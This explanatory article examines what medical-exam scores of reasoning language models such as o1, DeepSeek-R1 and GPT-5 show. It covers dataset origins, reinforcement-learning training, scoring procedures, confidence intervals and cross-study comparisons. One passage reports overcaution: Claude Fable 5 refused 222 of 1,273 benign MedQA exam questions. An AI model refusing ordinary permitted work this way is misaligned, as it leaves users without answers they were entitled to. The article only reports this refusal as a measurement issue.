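# Reasoning language models on medical licensing exams and question sets: what the scores can and cannot show

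## Medical exam questions, reasoning models and how a score is produced

Reasoning models are language models that write out intermediate steps before they give an answer. Developers train them to do this mostly through reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs over many trials. OpenAI released an early version of the first widely used one, o1, in September 2024, and researchers soon began testing such models on the kind of question used in medical licensing exams. The leading models now correctly answer well over 90% of the questions in some of these sets, while a human candidate needs roughly 60% to pass. How much these scores show depends on where the questions come from, how the models learn to reason, and how their written answers are scored.

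### The US licensing exam

Most of this work is based on the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE), which the Federation of State Medical Boards and the testing organization NBME run together. State medical boards use the results when deciding whom to license. According to USMLE's *2027 Bulletin of Information* (2026), the exam has three parts. Step 1 has about 280 multiple-choice questions on the basic sciences. Step 2 Clinical Knowledge (Step 2 CK) has about 316 on patient care under supervision. Step 3, for doctors about to practice unsupervised, takes two days and has about 412 multiple-choice questions and 13 or 14 computer simulations in which the candidate manages a case over time. The question sets that researchers give to language models leave out those simulations.

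Test makers call a single question with its answer options an item. Most USMLE items open with a vignette, a short written patient case. One example in USMLE's *Step 2 CK Formats & Questions* describes a woman with type 1 diabetes, failing kidneys and anemia, and asks for the most likely cause of the anemia from a list of ten. Every item has at least four options, and the candidate has to pick the best one, because some of the wrong ones may be partly right. Some items come with images or audio. Several hundred volunteer clinicians and educators write and review the material each year, and at least two committees check every item and revise or discard what is out of date.

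The percentage of items needed to pass varies by Step and by form (the particular set of items a candidate gets), but examinees typically need about 60% correct, according to USMLE's *Scores & Transcripts*. Candidates receive either a pass or fail result (Step 1, since 2022) or a three-digit score. The pass mark for Step 2 CK is 218, up from 214 before July 2025. USMLE (2024) put the average for first-time takers from US and Canadian schools at 249, with a standard deviation of 15, so the pass mark is about two standard deviations below the average. The average seems to be about 74% of items correct. That figure comes from a blog post, The Sheriff of Sodium's *How is the three-digit USMLE score calculated?* (2020), whose author found it in a paper on an unnamed licensing exam of about 320 items and inferred that the exam was Step 2 CK. A model that got 90% correct would score well above both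 the pass mark and the typical candidate, if it were answering the same questions.

Researchers usually test models on substitutes for the real exam questions, because the real ones are confidential. The USMLE program threatens legal action against anyone who reproduces its questions, even from memory.

### The question sets

MedQA is the substitute most often used to support claims that a model "passed the USMLE". Jin, Pan and colleagues (2020), in *What Disease does this Patient Have?*, built it from questions in English and in simplified and traditional Chinese. In the main text they describe the sources as real and mock medical board exams, but in the appendix they specify that they scraped the US questions from three exam-preparation websites, Medbullets, AMBOSS and Lecturio. The 12,723 English items are therefore practice questions in the style of the exam, and any real exam questions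 among them would have come through those websites.

Jin and colleagues also changed the items to stay within fair use. They shuffled the options and deleted one wrong option at random from each question, which left four options and an expected score of 25% for blind guessing. Of 100 items they sampled from the English part, 98 described a patient and two asked for a bare fact. They set aside 1,273 items for testing, and "the MedQA score" usually means the score on these items.

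MedQA has no pass mark. Jin and colleagues left out a human comparison because the best students get nearly everything right and weak students fail. The 60% threshold that later papers apply to MedQA comes from the real exam, where committees vet the questions and the passing score varies between versions of the test.

*MedMCQA* (Pal, Umapathi and Sankarasubbu, 2022) is much larger than MedQA, with about 193,000 four-option questions from mock tests and two Indian entrance exams for postgraduate medical training (AIIMS PG and NEET PG). Its questions average about 13 tokens (words or pieces of words), against about 117 in the English part of MedQA, and many ask directly for a fact, a drug or a dose. Pal and colleagues noticed that exams tend to repeat similar questions, so they split the data by exam, using mock tests for training, NEET PG for development and AIIMS PG for the final test. They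 also dropped development and test questions that were nearly identical to others. Jin and colleagues removed duplicates from MedQA but split it at random. MedMCQA is still in use, for example in the benchmark suite *Medmarks* (2026).

PubMedQA is a different kind of dataset from MedQA and MedMCQA, though papers often report all three together. The model gets the abstract of a research article and a question about its finding, and answers yes, no or maybe. Liévin, Hother and colleagues (2024), in *Can large language models reason about medical questions?*, call it a reading-comprehension dataset. They put expert human performance at 78%, compared with 87% on MedQA and 90% on MedMCQA.

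Researchers also regularly use MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a general benchmark of 57 school, university and professional subjects. They usually take six of these as its medical part: anatomy, clinical knowledge, college biology, college medicine, medical genetics and professional medicine. Liévin and colleagues found MedQA's questions harder than MMLU's USMLE-style ones. Another regular source is the USMLE program, which publishes more than 100 free sample items for each Step. These are the closest questions to the real exam that researchers can use openly, but there are few of them, and anyone assembling training text from the web can collect them too.

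| Question set | Where the items come from | Answer format | Items for scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA (US part) | Exam-preparation websites | Four options | 1,273 |
| MedMCQA | Indian postgraduate entrance exams | Four options | 4,183 (development) or 6,150 (test) |
| PubMedQA | Abstracts of research articles | Yes, no or maybe | 500 |
| MMLU, medical subjects | Practice questions found online | Four options | About 1,100 over six subjects |
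| Official USMLE samples | The USMLE program | Four or more options | More than 100 per Step |

### How a model learns to reason

An ordinary language model learns to predict the next token of a text. Its developers then tune it on example answers and human preferences. Given an exam question, it can answer with just a letter. In 2022 researchers found that a prompt such as "Let's think step by step" made models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before answering, and that this often improved the answers. *Medical Reasoning in the Era of LLMs* (Ma, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) describes how developers then moved from prompting for these steps to training models that produce them by default.

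The best public account of that training is *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The company started with a model that had only learned to predict text and gave it questions with checkable answers. For each question, the model wrote 16 attempts, each with its working between a pair of markers and then a final answer. A simple program rewarded an attempt if its answer matched the reference and gave a further reward for following the layout, but nobody graded the working.

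The 16 attempts then compete with one another. If r₁ to r₁₆ are their rewards, attempt i gets the "advantage"

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the rewards) / (standard deviation of the rewards)

and the training procedure makes the text of attempts with a positive advantage more likely and the text of the others less likely, within limits that stop the model from changing too fast. Suppose four of the 16 attempts are right, and leave the layout reward aside. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each right attempt gets about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all 16 are right, or all wrong, there is nothing to tell them apart and the model learns nothing from that question. The DeepSeek team repeated this for 10,400 steps with 32 questions in each.

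Over that time the model's accuracy on a 2024 US mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers also grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands. Training did not directly reward length, but longer reasoning led to the right answer more often. The model began to re-examine its earlier steps in its reasoning trace, the text of its working, and at one point in training the word "wait" suddenly became more frequent.

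This first model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, mixed English with Chinese and was hard to read. To make the released DeepSeek-R1, the team first tuned the model on several thousand cleaned-up traces written in a conversational first person, then ran the reinforcement learning again. They then tuned it on about 800,000 more examples and finished with a round of training that also rewarded helpful and harmless answers. The friendly first-person style of R1's traces is therefore partly a product decision. The team warn that this style may lead users to trust the model more than they should, and that the humanlike patterns mainly reflect the team's engineering.

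Some of the training resembled a medical exam. About 22,000 of the questions were multiple-choice science items with four to eight options, 30.7% of them on biology and 7.3% on "other topics such as health and medicine". The model received the full reward for choosing the correct option and nothing otherwise. A random guess on a four-option item therefore earns the reward one time in four, and bad reasoning that ends on the right letter earns it too. Liu, Liu and Wright (2026), in *Benchmark Integrity and Reasoning-Trace Errors in Medical Question Answering*, distinguish such outcome rewards from process rewards, which also grade the steps. They argue that outcome rewards are enough in mathematics but that in medicine the logic has to be as sound as the conclusion. Some medical models nevertheless learn from the answer alone. Ma and colleagues describe two, AlphaMed and BioMed-R1, whose developers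 used simple rewards such as multiple-choice accuracy and found that multi-step reasoning emerged without worked examples.

Four reasoning models dominate the early medical studies. OpenAI released the full o1 in December 2024, after a preview, and the smaller, cheaper o3-mini on January 31, 2025. Google released Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking as an experimental model in December 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 came out in January 2025. Much less is public about the OpenAI and Google models than about DeepSeek-R1. OpenAI has confirmed that it used large-scale reinforcement learning on chains of thought but has not published a recipe, and Google has disclosed even less. Wang, Xiong and colleagues compared all four models in *Reasoning-driven large language models in medicine* and considered it an advantage that such models reveal their intermediate steps. This applies more to DeepSeek-R1 than to o1, because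 OpenAI showed users a summary of o1's reasoning rather than the raw trace.

The makers of all four models have since replaced them with stronger ones. Medical publishing is much slower than model development. Liu and colleagues queried o1 in January 2025, and their paper appeared in June 2026. Model names in published results also need checking, because Liu and colleagues state in their methods that their "o1" is the preview version.

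### From a vignette to a percentage

The scoring itself is simple. Take an invented item:

> A 61-year-old woman with bipolar disorder has had vomiting, a coarse tremor and an unsteady walk for three days. She has taken the same dose of lithium for eight years. Two weeks ago another doctor prescribed a drug for high blood pressure. Which drug most likely led to her symptoms? (A) Amlodipine (B) Hydrochlorothiazide (C) Metoprolol (D) Doxazosin

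The answer key (the option the dataset records as correct) is B, because hydrochlorothiazide makes the kidneys retain lithium, which can build up to a toxic level.

A script first turns the exam question into a prompt containing the vignette, the answer options and an instruction to finish with a single letter. A test that uses only this prompt is called zero-shot, while a few-shot test puts some solved questions before it. Few-shot prompts helped many older models, but the DeepSeek team found that they consistently made R1 perform worse, and recommends zero-shot prompts.

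Then the model generates its trace. For this item it might identify lithium toxicity from the tremor and the unsteady walk, go through the four drugs, recall the effect of thiazide diuretics on the kidney, recheck amlodipine, and end with "Answer: B". Next a program has to find the letter. If the output follows the expected format, the program only needs to search for the text after "Answer:". Extracting the letter was harder with older models, so Liévin and colleagues used two prompts, one to produce the chain of thought and a second, along the lines of "Therefore the answer is", to get a letter. The second prompt can produce a letter even when the reasoning hasn't settled on one. A medical expert on their team read 50 chains of thought, and in 47% of those that led to a wrong answer, the model had not narrowed the options down to one.

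The program compares the letter with the key and records 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. It does not score the trace, so a model that blamed the woman's tremor on a stroke instead of lithium toxicity would still get the point if it answered B. Correct reasoning earns no credit if the letter is wrong. Accuracy is the number of points divided by the number of items.

Liu and colleagues ran MedQA in roughly this way. They gave o1 each of the 1,273 test items once, with the temperature (the setting that controls randomness) at zero, and compared its output with the answer key. Other researchers use ensembling, which means running each question several times and taking the most common answer. Liévin and colleagues used up to 100 runs per question with Codex, an older OpenAI model, and accuracy rose as they added runs. Two percentages for the same model on the same items may therefore come from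 quite different amounts of computing.

### How much of a score is chance

A different draw of questions would have given a slightly different percentage. If p is the accuracy as a fraction and n the number of items, the usual measure of this uncertainty is the standard error:

standard error = √( p(1 − p) / n )

The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the score. For a model that gets 96% on the 1,273 items of MedQA, the standard error is √(0.96 × 0.04 / 1,273), or about 0.0055, and the interval is about plus or minus 1.1 percentage points. For a model that gets 93% on a set of 100 items, roughly the size of an official sample exam or of the medical genetics part of MMLU, the standard error is √(0.93 × 0.07 / 100), or about 0.026, and the interval is plus or minus 5 points, so the model's true accuracy might be 88% or 98%.

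Comparisons between models are even less certain, because both scores are uncertain. If one model gets 96% on MedQA and another gets 95%, the uncertainty on the gap is about plus or minus 1.6 points if the results are treated as independent, which is larger than the gap itself. Since both models answered the same questions, an analyst can compare them better by counting the questions that only one of them got right, but this requires item-by-item results.

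The formula assumes that the items are a random draw from a large pool of similar ones and that each is a fair test. It does not account for items that were in the training data or for wrong answers in the key, and MedQA does contain faulty items. These errors shift the score in one direction, and adding more items of the same sort does not cancel them out.

### Five claims a score can serve

People cite the same percentage to support very different claims. The list below runs from the weakest claim to the strongest, and each needs stronger evidence than the one before.

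1. The model answers these items correctly. This is close to what the scoring program measures. It needs a correct key, a named model version and a known procedure, and the main uncertainty left is whether a second run would give the same letters.
2. It would answer unseen items of the same kind about as well. Here the standard error applies, provided that the model did not meet the test items in training.
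3. It gets the answers by reasoning through the case. Recalling a similar question, or picking up on the wording of the options, would earn the same points. The woman on lithium is a common type of exam case, and a model could link "lithium" and "blood pressure" to "thiazide" without working out what is wrong with her.
4. It would do well at clinical tasks. In the vignette someone has already taken the history, kept the details that matter and listed four possible answers, one of which is right. A doctor meeting this patient would first have to find out about the new prescription.
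5. People who use it would do better. This is a claim about doctors and patients as well as the model: what they type in, whether they notice a wrong answer, and whether they act on a right one. To test it, someone has to compare people who have the model with people who don't.

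## What o1, o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and their successors scored

*A Preliminary Study of o1 in Medicine* (2024), which covers 37 medical datasets, came out in September, the same month as o1-preview. In November, Nori, Usuyama and colleagues (2024) published a fuller set of exam scores in *From Medprompt to o1*. Most of the team worked at Microsoft and one member worked at OpenAI, so the test was not fully independent. They gave o1-preview each question zero-shot and compared its scores with those of GPT-4 and GPT-4o, earlier OpenAI models without o1-preview's training in reasoning.

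| Question set (all zero-shot) | GPT-4 | GPT-4o | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 78.9% | 84.4% | 96.0% |
| MedMCQA, development items | 69.5% | 76.4% | 83.9% |
| MMLU clinical knowledge | 86.0% | 89.1% | 93.6% |
| MMLU medical genetics | 91.0% | 96.0% | 99.0% |
| MMLU anatomy | 80.0% | 88.2% | 93.3% |
| MMLU professional medicine | 93.0% | 97.4% | 97.0% |
| MMLU college biology | 95.1% | 95.1% | 98.6% |
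| MMLU college medicine | 76.9% | 85.6% | 90.2% |
| USMLE Step 1 sample exam | 80.7% | 89.8% | 91.6% |
| USMLE Step 1 self-assessment | 83.5% | 87.5% | 92.4% |
| USMLE Step 2 sample exam | 81.7% | 89.1% | 92.5% |
| USMLE Step 2 self-assessment | 84.8% | 91.8% | 93.4% |
| USMLE Step 3 sample exam | 89.8% | 93.1% | 96.4% |
| USMLE Step 3 self-assessment | 81.3% | 80.6% | 80.7% |

o1-preview's biggest gain over GPT-4o is on MedQA, where it got about 51 of the 1,273 items wrong and GPT-4o got about 199 wrong. The gap of 11.6 points has a margin of error of about 2.3 points by the standard error formula, so chance does not explain it. Chance does not explain the 7.5-point gap on MedMCQA either. With a plain prompt, o1-preview also beat the 90.2% that the same group had earlier got from GPT-4 Turbo on MedQA. That earlier score had required Medprompt, a pipeline that picks worked examples for each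 question, asks for a chain of thought and takes a vote over several runs.

The gains are much smaller on the official sample exams, where o1-preview beat GPT-4o by 1.8, 3.4 and 3.3 points on the three Steps. If each sample has about 120 items, the average gap of 2.8 points is uncertain by about 4 points, so these questions alone would not show that o1-preview is the better model. The gains are small partly because GPT-4o already answered about nine in ten questions correctly, which left little room for improvement.

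All three models scored around 81% on the Step 3 self-assessment, although scores on the Step 3 sample exam rose from 89.8% to 96.4% across the same models. Since the models differ so much in strength, their similar scores on the self-assessment most likely reflect a problem with its questions. Some may refer to pictures that a text prompt leaves out, or the answer key may be wrong, but confirming either would require the models' answers to each question.

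*O1 Replication Journey* (2025), by another team, reports scores for o1-preview and GPT-4o on the same 1,273 MedQA items. o1-preview got 95.1%, close to the 96.0% that Nori and colleagues found. GPT-4o got 88.8%, or 91.0% with a chain-of-thought prompt, compared with 84.4% in the earlier test. o1-preview's lead over GPT-4o was therefore 11.6 points in the earlier test and 6.4 points in the later one, or 4.1 when GPT-4o had the chain-of-thought prompt.

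### The early reasoning models side by side

Wang and colleagues benchmarked o1, o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking on medical question answering for their Viewpoint in *The Lancet Digital Health*. They did not treat the results as enough for clinical use, and said the work still needed includes validation in real settings, more rigorous benchmarking, and models that are cheaper to run.

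The clearest scores for o1 and DeepSeek-R1 on licensing questions come from *Comparative benchmarking of the DeepSeek large language model on medical tasks* (Tordjman, Liu and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2025), which also tested Llama 3.1-405B, a large conventional model from Meta. On USMLE questions, o1 got 95% right, DeepSeek-R1 92% and Llama 83%. The gap between o1 and R1 is only weak evidence that o1 is better, because two equally good models would show a gap at least this wide about one time in 25 (P = 0.04). The evidence that R1 beats Llama is much stronger (P < 0.001). On written patient cases, o1 and R1 scored about the same.

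There is less evidence on o3-mini. *Comparative Assessment of Large Language Models in Optics and Refractive Surgery* ranked it second, nearly 4% behind o1, on multiple-choice questions about lenses and eye surgery. Much of the head-to-head testing of these models comes from ophthalmology, where the rankings contradict each other.

### A reversal of rank

*Benchmarking Next-Generation Reasoning-Focused Large Language Models in Ophthalmology* (Zou, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2025) tested the same four models zero-shot on 5,888 ophthalmology questions from MedMCQA. o1 scored highest at 90.2%, followed by DeepSeek-R1 at 88.8%. On a sample of 100 questions, R1 was the slowest, at about 40 seconds per question, and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking was the fastest, at about 7 seconds.

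Xu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 outperforms Gemini 2.0 Pro, OpenAI o1, and o3-mini*, found the opposite order. In February 2025 they tested the models on 130 questions from a Chinese exam for senior ophthalmologists, in Chinese and in English translation. Their Google model was Gemini 2.0 Pro, not Flash Thinking. In Chinese, R1 scored 86.2%, Gemini 71.5%, o3-mini 69.2% and o1 68.5%. In English, R1 scored 80.8%, Gemini 74.6%, o1 72.3% and o3-mini 57.7%.

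On the 5,888 questions, o1 leads R1 by 1.4 points, give or take about 1.1. The lead is probably real for questions of this kind, but it is small, about 82 questions. With only 130 questions, the margin of uncertainty is 10 points. R1 leads o1 by 17.7 points in Chinese, which is unlikely to be due to chance, and by 8.5 points in English, where by this calculation the lead could be zero.

Xu and colleagues used a sharper test, McNemar's, which counts only the questions that exactly one of the two models got right. In English, R1 got 105 questions right and o1 got 94, a difference with P = 0.027. With the exact version of the test, that P value fits 16 questions that only R1 got right and 5 that only o1 did, so the English ranking of the two models depends on 21 questions. The difference would not be significant after a standard correction for multiple comparisons, since Xu and colleagues compared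 R1 with three models in two languages.

Chance might explain the English result but is unlikely to explain the Chinese one. It also cannot easily explain why one of the two models leads the other by 1.4 points in one study and trails it by 17.7 in another, so the tests must differ in ways that affect the scores.

Language is the easiest difference to check, because Xu and colleagues asked the same questions in Chinese and English. R1's lead over o1 shrank from 23 questions in Chinese to 11 in English. They note that DeepSeek-V2, an earlier model from the same company, was trained on 1.12 times as much Chinese text as English, which may be why R1 does better in Chinese. They could not explain why o3-mini did so much worse in English. DeepSeek-R1 also translated the questions into English. An ophthalmologist checked the translations, and R1 did not see the answers while translating, but a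 model may answer questions more accurately when they are in its own phrasing.

The Chinese questions also differ in format, with five to nine options, against four in MedMCQA, and one to six correct answers. A model that left out a correct option or added a wrong one got no credit for the question. The answer key reflects local practice. On one question, the models had to choose tests to tell a swelling of the tear gland from an infection of it. R1 matched the key by choosing a blood test and an ultrasound scan, while o1 and Gemini chose an MRI scan and were marked wrong. Xu and colleagues concede that MRI can also tell the two conditions apart, but say its cost keeps it from being the first choice.

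The way the models were accessed may also have affected the scores. Xu and colleagues reached o3-mini and Gemini through their makers' programming interfaces and R1 through another company's servers. They had no such access to o1, so they used the ordinary chat window. All the models ran on default settings and answered each question once in each language. A chat product can come with hidden instructions or a different amount of reasoning, and we can't tell from the scores whether this helped or hurt o1.

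The answers to MedMCQA's official test questions are not public (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026, *From Small to Large*), so anyone who needs answers has to use the training or development items. Because the development set has only 4,183 items across all subjects, at least 1,700 of the 5,888 ophthalmology questions must come from the set published for training models, and probably most of them do.

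*Can OpenAI o1 Reason Well in Ophthalmology?* (Srinivasan, Ai and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study by many of the same people, suggests that this could matter. It tested models on 6,990 ophthalmology items from MedMCQA, and o1-preview came first with 88%. Llama-3-8b, a small open model, came second with 83%, ahead of GPT-4o at 82% and GPT-4 at 75%. That is a very strange result for a small model, especially since its successor, Llama 3.1 8B, scored only 61.8% on MedQA in *O1 Replication Journey*. Training on the MedMCQA items would produce this pattern, but the score alone can't prove that Llama-3-8b was trained on them.

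Other ophthalmology tests do not settle whether o1 or R1 is better. *A comparative analysis of DeepSeek R1, DeepSeek-R1-Lite, OpenAi o1 Pro* used 493 board-style questions in English and found o1 Pro, a version of o1 that uses more computing, ahead of R1 by 83.4% to 72.5%. That gap is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it does not show that standard o1 is better than R1. Xu and colleagues also cite a test by Mikhail and colleagues, on English questions with four options, in which o1 and R1 did about equally well. Outside ophthalmology, they cite Mondillo and colleagues, who found o1 ahead on pediatric questions by 92.8% to 87.0%. Overall, o1 seems to be slightly better than R1 on English exam questions, and R1 better on at least one set of Chinese ones.

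### Later models, up to late 2026

Nananukul and Kejriwal provide the most recent scores under a single procedure, having run fourteen models in September 2026 with the same prompt and the temperature at zero. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and the Chinese model Qwen 3.7 Plus tied for first place on MedQA with 94.7%. They also tied at 83.8% on a sample of 1,000 MedMCQA items. GPT-5.6 Luna led with 89.1% on MedBullets, a set of about 300 cases written for USMLE preparation.

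These scores are almost exactly the ones o1-preview got two years earlier in *O1 Replication Journey*: 95% or 96% on MedQA, 83.9% on MedMCQA, and 89.3% on MedBullets. The visible progress is among smaller models. All fourteen models in the 2026 test scored above 60% on MedQA, including one with just 4 billion parameters (a model's adjustable numbers). MedGemma 27B, a Google model specialized for medicine, scored 84.7% over four question sets, higher than two general models more than ten times its size. Small models still trailed larger ones from the same developers by 8.7 points on average.

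Anthropic's Claude models sometimes refuse to answer, a complication that earlier studies hardly had to deal with. Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems*, tested three Claude models and OpenAI's GPT-5 on MedQA, zero-shot and without extended thinking. Claude Fable 5 refused 222 of the 1,273 questions. It scored 79.7% if refusals count as errors, which on its own would place it level with GPT-4. On the questions it answered, it scored 96.6%, the highest figure in the study.

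Leaving out refusals would inflate the score of a model that refused the hard questions, but that does not seem to have happened here. Fable 5 missed 258 questions, counting both refusals and wrong answers, and the other three models all answered the same 215 of those correctly. The refusals clustered in basic science, with 92.3% on Step 1 questions. The 96.6% score, which excludes refusals, is better evidence of the model's medical knowledge, but a student who typed in these questions would have got results closer to the 79.7%.

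The table puts the MedQA results together. Every row uses the same 1,273 items.

| Model | MedQA accuracy | Settings | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 78.9% | Zero-shot | Nori and colleagues |
| GPT-4o | 84.4% | Zero-shot | Nori and colleagues |
| GPT-4o | 88.8% | No chain-of-thought prompt | *O1 Replication Journey* |
| GPT-4o | 91.0% | Chain-of-thought prompt | *O1 Replication Journey* |
| o1-mini | 90.7% | No chain-of-thought prompt | *O1 Replication Journey* |
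| o1-preview | 95.1% | No chain-of-thought prompt | *O1 Replication Journey* |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | Zero-shot | Nori and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.3% | Zero-shot, no extended thinking | Okonkwo and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 95.0% | Zero-shot, no extended thinking | Okonkwo and colleagues |
| GPT-5 | 96.0% | Zero-shot, no extended thinking | Okonkwo and colleagues |
| Claude Fable 5 | 79.7% (96.6% of those answered) | Zero-shot, no extended thinking | Okonkwo and colleagues |
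| GPT-5.6 Luna | 94.7% | One shared prompt, temperature 0 | Nananukul and Kejriwal |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 94.7% | One shared prompt, temperature 0 | Nananukul and Kejriwal |

Google's later model Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 98% on the basic science part and 90.7% on the clinical part of a set of questions from a British ophthalmology fellowship exam, according to Eyewire's *International study shows large language models now excel on ophthalmology specialty exams*. In *Comparative performance of GPT-4, GPT-o3, GPT-5, Gemini-3-Flash, and DeepSeek-R1 in ophthalmology*, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-5 was no more accurate or consistent than its predecessor, o3.

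Some researchers now test the newest models without exam questions. *KlinikeBench* (2026), for example, scores Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra on clinical consultations, including whether they ask the questions a doctor must ask.

### Comparing scores across studies

MedQA accuracy rose by 16 or 17 points from GPT-4 to o1-preview, far more than chance or a change of prompt seems likely to produce. Both studies that measured the gain over GPT-4o also found an improvement, but its size ranges from 4 to 12 points.

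The top models' scores are too close to support a ranking. From o1-preview onward, the leading scores in the table all lie between 94.3% and 96.6%, leaving aside Fable 5's refusals. The two zero-shot-style results for GPT-4o, from different research teams using identical items, differ by 4.4 points, so a gap of one or two points between models from different studies is very weak evidence that one is better. The table therefore doesn't show that GPT-5 is better than GPT-5.6 Luna, or that o1-preview is better than both Claude Opus models.

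Comparing scores between studies can be badly misleading, as the PubMedQA results show. Okonkwo and colleagues report 71.7% for GPT-5, while the weakest of the fourteen models tested by Nananukul and Kejriwal scored 74.8%. Those fourteen include several models small enough to run on a hospital's own computers, and the scores are not good evidence that these small models read research abstracts better than GPT-5 does. The two teams used different numbers of questions (1,000 and 500) and different prompts, and either difference could explain the gap.

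A grading program that is stricter about format can give lower scores to the same answers. *Medmarks* found in early trials that models sometimes lost points for right answers in the wrong format. Small models and those tuned for medicine did this most, but GPT-5.1 also sometimes wrote a paragraph where the prompt asked for a short answer. *Medmarks* then rewrote its grader to accept the letter, the text of the option or both.

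Changing the exam moves scores much more than changing the grader. On French medical questions, *MediQAl* (2025) reports scores of 73.2% for o3, 67.0% for DeepSeek-R1 and 61.0% for GPT-4o. On Arabic questions, the best single model in *Benchmarking the Medical Understanding and Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2025) was Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 76%. Models that score over 90% on MedQA can thus score 20 points or more lower on other exams. Language may be part of the cause, but the questions also differ, and their relative difficulty is unknown. Separating the effects of language and difficulty requires asking the same questions in both languages, as Xu and colleagues did. Models can also do poorly in English. *Poor Performance of Large Language Models* reports that only o1-preview clearly passed a British specialty exam in diabetes and endocrinology.

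To rank models fairly, one team must run them all on the same items with the same prompts and grader. *Medmarks* comes closest to this, with 61 models, and ranks them by win rate, which is roughly how often a model beats the others across the datasets. Gemini 3 Pro Preview came first on the tasks with checkable answers, which include MedQA and MedMCQA. It came eighth of the twelve models tested on the open-ended tasks, where other language models judged the answers.

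## What step-by-step reasoning adds to the score

o1-preview beat GPT-4o on MedQA by somewhere between 4 and 12 points, depending on who ran the test and how. People usually put that lead down to "reasoning", but the word covers several things. A user can ask an ordinary model to write out its steps. A developer can train a model until it writes them without any request. And anyone can spend more computation on a question, by letting the model write at greater length or by running the question many times and counting votes. o1-preview differs from GPT-4o in its training and also uses far more computation per question, so its score alone can't tell us which of these matters.

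### Asking an ordinary model for steps

At first, prompts that asked for step-by-step reasoning did little to improve accuracy on medical questions. Liévin and colleagues tested InstructGPT, an OpenAI model from 2022, with a direct prompt and five prompts that asked for a chain of thought, from "Let's think step by step" to "Let's derive the differential diagnosis". On MedQA, the direct prompt scored 46.0% and the chain-of-thought prompts averaged 46.1%. Chain of thought lowered accuracy from 44.0% to 40.4% on MedMCQA and from 73.2% to 59.9% on PubMedQA. Telling the model to reason like a medical expert worked no better than "Let's think step by step".

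A majority vote over six prompts helped more on MedQA, where it scored 50.0%, but it did worse than the direct prompt on the other two datasets. Liévin and colleagues reached 60.2% on MedQA, just above the 60% they took as the pass mark, using Codex with five worked examples in the prompt and 100 runs per question.

Nori, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?*, got much more out of GPT-4. Their pipeline, Medprompt, works like this:

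1. GPT-4 answers the dataset's training questions, writing a chain of thought for each. The pipeline throws away every question that GPT-4 got wrong and stores the rest with their reasoning.
2. For each test question, a separate model converts the text into a list of numbers, so that similar questions get similar numbers, and the pipeline picks the five closest stored questions.
3. The prompt shows those five with their reasoning and answers, then the test question with its options in random order.
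4. GPT-4 writes a chain of thought and an answer. The pipeline repeats this five times, shuffling the options each time, and takes the most common answer.

The shuffling is there because GPT-4 tends to favor certain positions in the list whatever the options say. Microsoft's *Advances in run-time strategies for next-generation foundation models* gives the MedQA score after each addition:

| Set-up | MedQA accuracy | Change |
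|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 81.7% | |
| Random solved examples | 83.9% | +2.2 |
| The same, with chains of thought | 87.3% | +3.4 |
| Similar examples instead of random ones | 88.4% | +1.1 |
| Vote over runs with shuffled options | 90.2% | +1.8 |

The chain of thought accounts for 3.4 of the 8.5 points, more than any other part. But Nori and colleagues warn that the parts interact, so adding them in a different order would have given different numbers. The 3.4 points also don't measure the effect of "think step by step" alone, because the model was also given solved examples to imitate.

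With five fixed examples and no voting, GPT-4 scored 83.8% when clinicians had written the reasoning in the examples and 86.9% when GPT-4 had written it. GPT-4's reasoning was longer and went in smaller steps. Nothing in the Medprompt pipeline is specific to medicine. It added an average of 7.3 points to the zero-shot score on exams in other fields, including law, accounting and electrical engineering, compared with 7.1 on the medical sets. Much of the gain therefore seems to come from handling multiple-choice questions better in general.

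### The same techniques on o1-preview

A year later, Nori and colleagues tested the parts of Medprompt on o1-preview and found that solved examples now tended to lower its scores. With a minimal prompt, the model scored 94.9% on MedQA. Adding five random examples lowered that score by 1.4 points, and adding five similar ones lowered it by 2.2 points, or about 28 questions. The researchers suggest that the examples confused the model. Similar examples raised the MedMCQA score by 1.2 points, but they slightly lowered average accuracy across the datasets.

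Voting over 15 runs per question still raised accuracy on every group of exams, by between 0.6 and 2.0 points. On MedQA it added 1.1 points to 94.9%, which gives 96.0%, the headline score for o1-preview. The paper's main table lists that score as zero-shot, but Microsoft labels the o1-preview results in its comparison chart as a zero-shot ensemble, so the 96.0% probably comes from voting. The 94.9% is close to the 95.1% in *O1 Replication Journey* and is the fairer number to compare with GPT-4o's 84.4%.

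Nori and colleagues also compared a prompt that asked for a quick response with one that asked for extended reasoning. The longer reasoning went with higher accuracy on four of the five groups of exams:

| Exam | Quick response | Extended reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 94.3% | 95.1% |
| Japanese licensing exam | 95.3% | 96.7% |
| USMLE sample exams | 92.6% | 93.1% |
| USMLE self-assessments | 91.8% | 92.2% |
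| MMLU, medical subjects | 94.9% | 94.7% |

The improvement is small, about ten questions on MedQA and four on the Japanese exam, though they call it meaningful. None of these differences is clearly larger than chance, and the main evidence of a real improvement is that most of them are in the same direction. The differences also don't show that the content of the model's reasoning is what helps. Nori and colleagues cite earlier work, outside medicine, in which models did better even when the intermediate tokens were meaningless, which suggests that part of the benefit comes from extra computation.

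### What the extra points cost

GPT-4o, given a few solved examples, answered all 1,273 MedQA questions with about 88% accuracy for about $5. GPT-4o with Medprompt reached 92% for about $50, and o1-preview with a vote over five runs reached 96% for about $500. These prices are from October 2024, when o1-preview cost six times as much per token as GPT-4o and OpenAI charged for the hidden reasoning tokens as output.

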